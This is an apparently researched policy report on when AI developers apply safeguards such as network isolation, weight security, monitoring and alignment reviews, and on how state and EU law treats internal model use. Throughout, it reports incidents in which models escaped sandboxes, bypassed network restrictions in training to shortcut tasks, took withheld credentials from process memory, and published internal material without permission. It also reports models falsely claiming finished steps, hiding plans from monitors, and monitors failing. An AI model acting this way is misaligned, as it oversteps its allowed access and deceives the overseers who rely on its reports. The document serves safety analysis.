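1 − (34/43)^10 ≈ 0.90

Anthropic's far lower figure of six runs in 141,006 is not comparable with AISI's. AISI's 43 runs all had internet access, whereas Anthropic's total consists of runs in which Claude could have obtained it. The July report does not state how many of those runs were actually connected.

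The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face escaped from a closed environment. Anthropic says they did so by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, whereas Claude, in Anthropic's own incident, used a connection that was already open. OpenAI's isolation was working when the test began, but it was inadequate to contain the models.

The same is true of a test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) describes how a researcher put the model in a restricted sandbox and told it to try to escape. It succeeded and emailed the researcher. Finding such a weakness before release is useful, but the model also posted details of what it had done on public websites without being asked. The researchers were apparently testing the same sandbox they relied on to keep the test private.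 A second barrier around it could have let them observe an escape without exposing anything outside.

| Case | Control | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four incidents in cybersecurity tests | Isolation from the internet | Absent, though the testers thought it was there |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | Isolation from the internet | Absent by choice |
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | Isolation from the internet | Inadequate |
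| Mythos Preview | Sandbox | Inadequate |
| Tip to the Philadelphia police | Rule against submitting forms | Probably absent |
| Forms on a government website | Practice site or an instruction to stop | No verdict possible |
| Web-page tool in Anthropic's October report | Limits built into the tool | Inadequate |

None of these is a proven ordering error. The best candidate is a classifier that Anthropic announced on 31 August. Anthropic designed it to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic later found that its live blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the cybersecurity incidents. So if this control had been in force from the start, it would probably have stopped those incidents, which is the report's usual sign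 that a control was introduced late.

But all of those runs ended before the classifier existed, so it was absent rather than late. Calling it late would turn any precaution invented after an accident into an ordering error. Anthropic had been running cybersecurity tests since February 2025, about 18 months before the announcement. Testing therefore began well before this kind of monitoring, but it would not be fair to say that anyone had planned both and put them in the wrong order.

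### What a closed test loses

Keeping every test offline would have prevented most of these incidents, but a model may behave differently if it can tell that its surroundings are artificial. The Decoder cites a study by Apollo Research and the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which found that language models are good at distinguishing tests from real tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 0.95 out of 1 at this when the material came from agents at work. Good behaviour in a simulation may therefore reflect how the model acts when it suspects a test.

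Bad behaviour in a simulation can be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had published its malicious package. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result does not show what they would do on the real internet.

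However, a model with a live connection may still not treat the test as real. In the original incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. The research model spent considerable time examining its connection and concluded that somebody had built a replica of the entire internet. Testers can therefore take on all the risk of live access without learning how the model behaves when it accepts that its actions have consequences.

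How much a closed test loses also depends on what it measures. A test of hacking skill needs a target that behaves like a real network, and most of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations are designed to run offline. The model can't look things up during such a test, so the result may understate what it could do with a search engine. Testers can partly compensate by supplying offline copies of manuals and software packages. Tests of web browsing lose more, since simulated sites are unlikely to reproduce the variety of real ones.

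Recorded traffic preserves some of that variety. The tester saves real pages and the servers' replies, then plays them back to the model. In the Philadelphia test, Claude could have invented its task and filled in a saved copy of the form without sending anything to the police, and the tester could still have judged the task and the completed form. But a recording contains replies only to requests somebody has already made. If the model tries something new, it gets an error or an implausible answer, which may end the task or reveal the test. Recordings therefore suit short tasks better than long ones in which each step depends on the last.

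Disposable accounts let testers use the real service while limiting what they can lose, but they do little to protect other people affected by the agent's actions. A false tip sent from a disposable account would still have been false, and using such an account would not have made the company that Opus 4.7 attacked any safer.

As a compromise, a proxy could let the model read live pages but hold anything it tries to submit until a person has checked it. That would probably have stopped the tip and the government forms. It would be less reliable against the other categories in Anthropic's October report, because a model can sometimes reach restricted data or exploit a flaw with a request that looks like ordinary reading. It would also slow down a long test if the model submitted many forms.

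Monitoring is another possible compromise, but it can fail for the same reason as the model's own judgement. Anthropic tried monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. They caught the other incidents they were tested on but missed the Mythos 5 one, because the monitor relied on the model's reasoning and classified the environment as simulated and the harm as unreal. The live monitors did better. A monitor used instead of a closed network should at least assess actions without depending on the model's explanation of them.

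Realistic details can make a simulation more dangerous if its isolation fails. Opus 4.7 found a real company because the exercise used that company's name, and Mythos 5 published its package because a fictional document included instructions for employees to install a package that did not exist. Using a domain name that ends in .test, which internet standards reserve for testing, would avoid the first problem. But an attentive model would recognize from that ending that it was in a test, so a tester might prefer a plausible name and check beforehand that nobody owns it.

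Testers who need live websites can start with a closed version of the exercise and give network access only to models that pass it. Mythos 5 chose the harmful action in about 80% of Anthropic's simulated runs, and five independent runs would almost certainly reveal the problem in a model like that. If a model chose the harmful action in 30% of runs, five runs would miss it 17% of the time and ten runs about 3%. However, the exercise has to include the circumstances that lead the model to misbehave. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its intended scope.

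## When do AI labs apply safeguards to a new model?

Developers test a new model at several points before the public can use it, and their own staff may put it to work in between. A typical path has six stages, which often overlap:

1. **Training.** The model first learns from text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which follows, it attempts tasks, often by running code, and graders reward good results.
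2. **Intermediate versions.** The developer saves versions along the way, called snapshots or checkpoints, and tests some of them.
3. **First internal access.** A small group of staff tries a snapshot.
4. **Wide internal use.** Staff across the company use the model, often as a coding agent that can reach the company's own systems.
5. **Outside testing.** Government bodies, specialist organisations and selected customers get access.
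6. **Public release.**

The exposure window opens at a different stage for each safeguard. A model needs limits on its network access as soon as it can run code, which is during training. Filters against misuse become important once people, including the company's own staff, might ask the model for help with an attack.

Models can already bypass restrictions during training. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document that describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic reports that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of its training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. It used the internet to download data that let it take a shortcut through the task. Anthropic saw no case of the model using the connection for anything else.

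### Danger before public release

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, which evaluates AI models, argues that testing a powerful model just before release is too late. Testing before sale suits cars and children's toys because most of the danger is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can be dangerous before release in three ways. Somebody could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run a copy. An employee could secretly misuse the model. Or the model could pursue goals its developer never intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company.

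Theft is the hardest of these to undo. A company can stop using a model internally or withdraw it from the public, but METR points out that the weights remain worth stealing even if training has stopped. Their theft is also worse than the theft of a password from a newly installed server, because the owner cannot cancel stolen weights as they would a password. The company therefore has to secure the weights by the time the first dangerous snapshot exists, whether or not anyone plans to use it.

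Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes internal deployment similarly. A company may run the model with weaker safeguards than customers would get, give it privileged access to internal systems, and use it for privileged purposes such as developing its successor. Anthropic provides examples of all three. Some of its tests use a "helpful only" version of the model without safeguards, its staff run coding agents inside the company's systems, and its models contribute to its AI research.

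METR recommended that companies test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use at the latest, secure the weights before developing stronger models, monitor what staff and agents do, and disclose how they decide to go ahead. It based these recommendations on an argument about what could happen and cited no case of a model causing serious harm inside a company. Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports part of that argument, because Mythos Preview misbehaved during training and internal use, though on a much smaller scale than METR feared.

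### What the companies' rules require

AI labs had no common practice in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked companies whether outside safety tests had finished before broad internal use of a model. One company said it had completed the tests beforehand, one said it had completed them afterward, and one said it had completed beforehand only the tests for certain risks, including hacking and scheming. The institute also asked what testing companies required for internal use. One company said it had no formal requirements, and another said it required the same effort as for external use.

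OpenAI answered the survey by citing its *Preparedness Framework*, which sorts dangerous abilities into levels. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI has to reduce the risks sufficiently before deploying it. If a model under development reaches Critical, the safeguards have to cover development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. In its answer, OpenAI extended the Critical requirement to models it forecast would reach that level, and said it had no models at that level.

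Some of the companies' 2026 documents still set no date for applying safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, including after deployment, which permits an early assessment but does not require one. Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it would extend the safety reviews it held before public launches to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities.

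Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mainly governs when the company must report on an internal model. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose certain risks well above those it has already analysed in public. The risks covered are sabotage by a misaligned model and automated research that speeds up AI development. Because the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, a model could be in use for months beforehand. The policy also requires a broader report every three to six months, in which Anthropic reviews earlier decisions to use such models internally. Both reports can help outsiders judge a decision afterwards, but neither requirement delays a model's first use.

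The table shows when the two companies with the most detailed documents applied five kinds of safeguard in 2026.

| Safeguard | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Some during training, before internal use | During development; no fixed date |
| Alignment review | Before wide use as an agent, starting with Mythos Preview | Before internal use, starting with GPT-6 Astra |
| Weight security | Company-wide controls; no date for each model | Extra encryption and access limits added during Astra's development |
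| Monitoring of use | During internal use; Anthropic later widened it | Partial at first, then all use of Astra with tools |
| Misuse filters | In place at general release; reduced for some earlier tests | In place at release; off for some earlier tests |

Testers weakened the filters in the last row to measure hacking ability. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced safeguards to commit to best practices. It is also building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intends.

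### A 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic put Claude Mythos Preview into internal use on 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. For the first time, the company held a review before wide internal use. With earlier models, staff could use a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview was so much more capable that Anthropic wanted some assurance that it would not damage the company's systems.

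According to the system card, the review lasted 24 hours. During that time, only a small group could use the model, and nobody could run it in agent tools such as Claude Code. Specialists in alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), security and the study of models' internal workings ran about a dozen sets of tests at once:

- An automated investigator put the model in invented situations and looked for misconduct. In one variant, the researchers suppressed the model's awareness that it might be in a test.
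- The model worked through a week of real requests that staff had made to earlier coding agents, and monitoring software checked the results.
- Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.
- Other tests looked at whether it could evade safeguards or was deliberately underperforming.

Research leaders considered the findings before they lifted the block. The review found no sign of hidden goals, and the model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. But the model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not.

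Anthropic finished the review before wide internal use began, so the window formula gives no window if it is measured from that point. However, the small group had access for up to 24 hours before the review's result, and the model had acted in training before that.

The review was done in time for wide use but missed the worst behaviour. Over the following weeks, Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with versions earlier than the final one. In several cases the model searched the memory of running programs and found credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including some for messaging services and the company's code repository. It once published internal technical material on a public page against the user's wishes. When a researcher asked it to stop one test, it stopped everyone's similar tests, despite specific warnings to be careful.

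Anthropic concluded that the review had not tested the model enough in long sessions, where these problems tended to occur. The automated investigator has difficulty simulating a long session convincingly, and a small group of testers cannot reproduce the variety of work that a whole company gives a model. The short deadline also led the team to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

Testers can also miss rare behaviour. By the same calculation as for AISI's runs, they need about 3/p runs for a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs in a fraction p of runs. The table applies this to rates in the system card. The last three rates are upper limits, so testers would need more runs than the table shows.

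| Behaviour | Rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around network restrictions in training | about 0.05% | 6,000 |
| Trying to bypass restrictions in internal use | below 0.01% | 30,000 |
| Putting confidential data on pages outsiders could open | below 0.0002% | 1.5 million |
| Clearly covering up a violation in Claude Code | below one in a million | 3 million |

Anthropic's automated investigation normally consists of 2,300 sessions, which would have about a 21% chance of revealing behaviour that occurs in 0.01% of sessions. The real chance may have been higher, because Anthropic enlarged the investigation for this review and the investigator tries to provoke misconduct. A larger replay of real work would help detect some of these behaviours. OpenAI has run a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, which would almost certainly reveal behaviour that occurs in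 0.01% of tasks but would have only about a 10% chance of revealing behaviour that occurs in 0.0002%.

Changing the tests would therefore have helped more than extending the same review to a week. Anthropic plans to rehearse the tests on an earlier snapshot and to run more of them in the software its agents actually use. It intends to repeat the review for future models.

Some protections could have worked without anyone knowing how the model would behave. Anthropic added classifiers and a proxy after finding that the model sometimes put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open. An operator can set up a proxy before a model arrives, so adding it afterwards is the closest the rollout came to applying safeguards in the wrong order. It may not have been an error, because Anthropic seems to have thought of these measures only after seeing the behaviour. A proxy that allowed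 ordinary use of GitHub might also have missed the public GitHub page mentioned above.

The public learned about the model's risks when Anthropic announced it. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this was probably later than Anthropic's policy allowed. The version then in force, 3.0, took effect on the day internal use began and required a risk discussion for some internal models within 30 days. If the clock started that day, the deadline was 26 March, and Anthropic missed it by 12 days. The piece also suggests that an earlier release to a few outside customers may have triggered the duty immediately. But if the clock started only when Anthropic judged the model to be significantly riskier, as version 3.4 provides, the public dates don't show whether Anthropic was late.

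Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the announcement, set out the company's case that the risk was low. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, has examined whether Anthropic's assessment would have caught a model with coherent hidden goals. Redwood thinks such assessments are not yet critical, because a model at this level seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. This is somewhat reassuring about Mythos Preview, but it also means that the quality of the review matters more for stronger models.

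### Safeguards added while GPT-6 Astra was in development

OpenAI first reached the Critical level in the summer of 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. It had already paused risky research work and tightened its controls after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that recent tests could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. OpenAI required stricter isolation, stronger protection of the weights and monitoring of all Astra agents, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet these requirements.

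| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI pauses model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI applies stricter rules to Astra and pauses work that does not meet them |
| 18 August | Many Astra workloads are still waiting to move to safer environments |
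| 28 August | A large training run restarts under the new rules |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

Pausing the work limited the exposure, but Astra workloads had already been running without these safeguards. The framework had promised safeguards during development for Critical models, but they were triggered by tests of a model that OpenAI was already developing and using. OpenAI has reported no harm from Astra during that time.

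Monitoring is the clearest example of the delay, because OpenAI already had a system for it. As OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains, the company had concentrated on internal coding agents and the most advanced training runs, and left out some other runs in which models used tools. Its new system works in stages:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step.
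2. If they find something suspicious, more powerful automated investigators examine the model's actions and its available reasoning.
3. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes.
4. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the work.

A serious violation could therefore continue for about an hour after the system detected it. That may be fast enough to interrupt a long attack, but it is too slow to prevent the theft of a key. By November, OpenAI had faster ways to stop a model. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops training if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research work, it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction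 to do so. Those 35 seconds don't include the time taken to notice the problem and give the instruction.

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of its most capable models, after outside testers reported a gap.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two further steps that OpenAI introduced for internal use. Astra models must pass an alignment evaluation and then go through a period of restricted use before staff more widely can run them as coding agents. OpenAI does not say how long this period lasts. This process is somewhat more cautious than Anthropic's for Mythos Preview, because passing the tests does not immediately open the model to everyone.

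Monitoring a model from the start may still not be enough. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. It was also less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, although other tests suggested that it was less inclined than Sol to break rules.

### Can a safeguard come before the model?

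Developers can only forecast a model's abilities before the model exists, as METR recommends, and forecasts are unreliable. According to Anthropic (2026), the company admitted in 2024 that its techniques could not confidently predict how much more scaling it would take for a model to reach a dangerous level. Mythos Preview later improved by more than the previous trend suggested, so a forecast based on that trend would have been too low.

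This limits testing more than it limits containment. A developer can apply default deny to the next model by assuming it is dangerous, starting it in a closed environment, and relaxing the restrictions when tests show that it is safe. OpenAI did something similar on 7 August, when it acted because it could not rule out the Critical level. It could have made the same assumption from the first snapshot of Astra, although that would have meant applying strict safeguards before knowing whether the model needed them.

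OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running it, and says that securing its research environments caused great expense and delay. A company that applied the strictest rules to every small experiment would spend much of this money on harmless models. It could instead base the rules on the size of the training run and apply the strictest to any run expected to produce its most capable model.

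Testing during training also narrows the gap. After its pause, OpenAI held back its largest run while it trained smaller models and studied their behaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. A developer can gather evidence from one snapshot before training the next, but has to repeat this for every snapshot because each may behave differently. Firewall tests also need repeating after an update, but the engineer usually knows what the update changed, whereas an AI developer has no list of changes that shows the effects of further training.

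The second objection is that some safeguards have to be tuned on the model itself. This is largely true of OpenAI's first layer of detectors, which read a model's internal activity. That activity can differ between models, so OpenAI probably has to adjust the detectors for each new one. A filter trained only on invented data may also block too much legitimate work. OpenAI says that using Astra internally shaped the safeguards it launched for customers, and Anthropic discovered the most serious problems with Mythos Preview only through monitored internal use. Banning internal use until every safeguard is perfect could therefore make the safeguards worse.

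Most safeguards need no such tuning, however, or need less of it:

| Safeguard | What it needs from the new model | Can it be ready first? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed network, narrow credentials | Nothing | Yes; a script or an older model can test them |
| Encryption and access limits for weights | Nothing | Yes |
| Logging of tool use | Nothing | Yes |
| Monitors that read text and actions | Examples of its behaviour, to improve accuracy | A version tuned on an older model can |
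| Detectors that read internal activity | Data from inside the model | Only after some training |
| Alignment review | A working snapshot | No, but it can precede wide use |

Anthropic described a text monitor of this sort in 2024, in which a small, cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model. Neither has to be the model being monitored. An older model can also help developers design tests. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a simulation in which models could attack surrounding systems instead of solving the assigned task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI can now run the same test on a later snapshot before staff use it.

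For safeguards that need the new model, a developer can begin with a small group, a closed network and test accounts. Like running a program in AppArmor's complain mode with invented data, this may miss unusual behaviour that appears only in real work. The developer then has to admit more users gradually and watch them closely, which OpenAI's restricted first period allows. Anthropic went from a small group to wide agentic use after one day.

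### The case against delaying release

A company may put off public release while it improves its safeguards, yet keep using the model internally. The length of this internal-only period is

L = t_release − t_internal

Here t_internal is the start of wide internal use. Delaying only the release by ten days makes L ten days longer, while delaying both the release and wide internal use by ten days leaves L unchanged. For Mythos Preview, L was already six weeks when Anthropic announced the model, and it kept growing because only selected partners received access.

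*Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Notes post written about four months after internal use began, argues that a longer L can increase the danger. Its author, one of the people behind the superhuman AI scenario *AI 2027*, expects companies to build the most dangerous models with the help of models they already use internally. If one of those models has bad goals, or serves only a few people, it could pass those goals or that loyalty on to its successor. By the time anyone tests the successor for public release, it may be able to hide its intentions, and commercial or international rivalry may make the release hard to stop.

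Public release also lets outsiders learn what AI can do and prepare for it, lets independent researchers study the model, and prevents powerful abilities from remaining with a few companies. AI Futures Notes expects a limited release to selected partners, like that of Mythos Preview, to miss most of these benefits. The comparison with infrastructure is of little help here, because a server's owner has no comparable reason to let strangers in before the firewall is on. For models nearly able to automate AI research, AI Futures Notes suggests public release before the company uses them for its own research, which reverses the usual order.

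The post also gives reasons for delay. Early release could help people build biological weapons or attack computers. It also lets competitors use the model to speed up their own research, which the author thinks may be the biggest drawback. Internal use may help a company learn whether its model is trustworthy, although the author would prefer that the company learn this in settings less sensitive than its own AI research. The author thinks delay probably reduces misuse in the short term and is unsure about the medium term. The author calls the conclusion tentative, and the reasoning is about models that do not exist yet.

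The argument is strongest against a company that delays release and changes nothing else. It is not an objection to delaying staff access to a model. If Anthropic had reviewed Mythos Preview for seven days instead of one, wide internal use would have started six days later. If Anthropic had still announced the model on 7 April, L would have been 36 days at the announcement instead of 42. If it had also delayed the announcement by six days, L would have stayed at 42. The longer review would not have lengthened the secret period in either case.

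AI Futures Notes therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. OpenAI came closer to this in August 2026 than Anthropic did in February. OpenAI delayed part of Astra's development as well as its release, which came 27 days after the company announced that the model might be Critical. Anthropic delayed internal use of Mythos Preview by a day and general release by months. It had security reasons, since the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Giving the model first to organisations that could repair such flaws was a reasonable way to limit misuse, but it did not protect Anthropic's own systems, where staff had been using the model since February.

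## What do laws require before a model is first used inside a lab?

When Anthropic put Claude Mythos Preview into internal use in February 2026, California law already required the company to consider a model's catastrophic risks before using the model extensively. The law did not specify which tests to run or for how long, so a 24-hour review could comply. New York has since completed a similar law, and the European Union's AI Act may also cover some internal use.

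A legal duty takes effect at a particular event, such as the start of training, first use by staff or public release. Product law usually applies only once a product goes on the market, as with the Cyber Resilience Act's rule on default settings. Duties also differ in what they require. A company can assess a model thoroughly and report the results on time while still running it on an open network, so only a duty to have a working safeguard limits what the model can do.

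### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is about very large harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. The harm from a false tip to the police falls far below that threshold.

The strictest duties apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the framework must explain, among other things, how the company secures unreleased weights and governs internal use.

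*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reviews the provisions that apply to internal use. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the public transparency report is due only when the model leaves the company. However, the company must review its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another schedule.

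SB 53 lets a company choose its safeguards but requires it to keep the promises in its framework. If the company promises to encrypt the weights from the first snapshot, leaving them unencrypted breaks the law. If it says only that risk assessment "may take place" at various stages, as OpenAI does in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a regulator has little to enforce. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less.

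New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its provisions on internal use are nearly identical to California's. But large developers must also register with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew the registration every two years. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

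The fines are small for companies of this size, since one just above the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's limit is $1 million per violation.

### The European Union

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to meet them. Companies that sign the code agree to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development. This commitment comes closer than either state law to requiring a working safeguard during training, although each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

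It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that only staff use. The Act's duties for models begin when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper, drawing on earlier legal work, argue that internal use can count as doing so. The Act treats supplying an AI system for the company's "own use" as putting it into service. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a model built into such a system should be considered placed on the market. On this reading, the Act would cover a lab that connects its model to tools and gives it to staff in the EU.

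However, the same recital excludes a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A lab could argue that an internal coding agent fits this description, but a regulator could answer that the agent is helping to build the next commercial model. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think work on commercial models should not qualify.

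Kwon and Casper's reading also leaves unclear whether internal use requires a Model Report. The Code requires this detailed report when a company places a model on the market. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, it should trigger the report too, but Kwon and Casper say that regulators would not normally receive one for a model used only internally.

| Law | Duty to assess | Duty to report | Duty to have a safeguard working |
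|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | When deciding on release or extensive internal use | Internal-use summary every three months; incidents; public report before release | Whatever the company's framework promises |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same | Same, with faster incident reports and registration | Same |
| EU AI Act with the Code | Throughout the model's life | Detailed report on placing on the market; serious incidents at any time | Reduce risks to a level the company has defined as acceptable |

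### Sixty days of internal use

Suppose a large company trains a model in 2027, lets its whole staff use it from day 0 and releases it on day 60. The company is subject to both state laws and has signed the EU's Code. It must send a summary every three months and sent the last one on day −20, so the next is due around day 71.

| Day | Event | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The company prepares | Register in New York; publish and follow a safety framework |
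| Up to 0 | Training | Assess and reduce systemic risks under the EU's Code |
| 0 | Extensive internal use begins | Review risk assessments under both state laws; the EU's duties for models on the market may begin |
| From 0 | An incident occurs | Report it within the legal time limits |
| 60 | Public release | Publish the state transparency reports; have the EU's Model Report ready |
| 71 | Three-monthly date | Send both states a summary of internal-use risks |

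By day 0, the company must have reviewed the risks and be following its own framework. It doesn't have to tell anyone outside the company about the model until day 60, unless something goes wrong or the EU's duties already apply. The states receive their summary of the risks of internal use 11 days after the model's public release.

That order depends on where day 0 falls in the reporting cycle. If day 0 falls at random in a 91-day cycle, the chance that a summary is due during 60 days of internal use is 60/91, or about 66%. For the 42 days between Mythos Preview's first internal use and its announcement, the chance is about 46%. More frequent summaries would raise these chances, but even a summary filed on day 0 can't keep a model contained.

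### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper found that the rules often fail to make clear when internal use counts. Neither state law defines "extensively", which could refer to how long a model is used, how much it is used, or how far the company relies on the results. The start date is fairly obvious when a whole company begins using a model on one day, but much less so when the company adds users gradually, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, although gradual access is safer. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, has a similar problem because it would forbid deployment that breaks its rules but defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody.

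The law could instead start the duty when a model does work the company relies on, reaches sensitive systems or runs with reduced safeguards. Those are the right things to look for, but regulators would depend on the company to report them. A limit on the total computing power used to run the model would be easier to check, though it might not track the risk closely. It would also leave an exposure window, because the company could use the model without meeting the duty until it reached the limit. Kwon and Casper note that such a limit would at least bound the exposure.

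Another gap comes from assessing a model at fixed points while it keeps changing. Staff may train an internal model further on the company's code, give it new tools or connect it to other models. Companies decide which changes are large enough to require a new disclosure. If a company makes 20 changes that each improve a dangerous ability by 2%, it may consider each one too small to disclose, but together they improve that ability by about 49% (1.02^20 ≈ 1.49). The EU's Code links new assessments to changes such as access to more tools, which is better than waiting for a set date, but the company still judges whether its earlier safety case has been "materially undermined".

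Regulators also know little about models that stay inside a company, because nobody outside sees them, whereas users, researchers and journalists examine released models. A regulator that can demand documents still has to know that there is something to ask for. The state summaries do not have to include the underlying test data, and neither state law provides an independent way to check them. SB 53 protects employees who report concerns if their work involves managing the risk of critical incidents, but the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

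New York's March amendments do little to close these gaps. Kwon and Casper wrote two months before Hochul signed the amendments, but their account already seems to reflect the agreed changes, including registration. Through registration, the state learns which companies to watch, but not which models they are running internally. The power to make rules, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as broad, is more promising because the Department of Financial Services could use it to define extensive use.

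The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has proposed a common format for reports on internal use that would suit California, New York and the EU. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, proposes that a company write a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report should argue that the model is safe to use, describe the safeguards and state what risk remains. It can generally focus on the most capable or most dangerous internal model. The company would share details about threats from its own staff mainly with regulators, in confidence.

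On the invented timeline, this would move the report from day 71 to about day 0. It would also partly answer the objection about changing models, because a large enough improvement would call for a new report. But the company would still decide what counts as substantial and would be describing its own safeguards. The format is guidance, so a company can ignore it if it meets the legal requirements another way.

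### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to apply earlier, and sets out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November. Lifland (2026) quotes the main provisions in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

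This would let the government veto internal use, but the quoted wording does not require a company to wait for permission. In the invented timeline, staff could start using the model on day 0 if the assessment was finished, and an agency could stop them later.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before anyone could use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait. The aim is to prevent a loop in which each model quickly builds a stronger one with little human understanding. Counted from day 0, a 60-day wait would end on the day of release and a 90-day wait a month after it. With the longer wait, the public could have the model before the company's own capability researchers did, which is close to the order that AI Futures Notes recommended.

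Other staff could still use the model from day 0, so the wait would not have stopped Mythos Preview from searching for withheld credentials during ordinary work. The wait also provides time without requiring any particular safeguard to be ready when it ends, so its value depends partly on the testing and blocking powers that go with it.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, during which its safety and security teams can use the model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls 14 days inadequate and discusses a scenario with six more generations of models. Even if each wait stopped all progress, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540.

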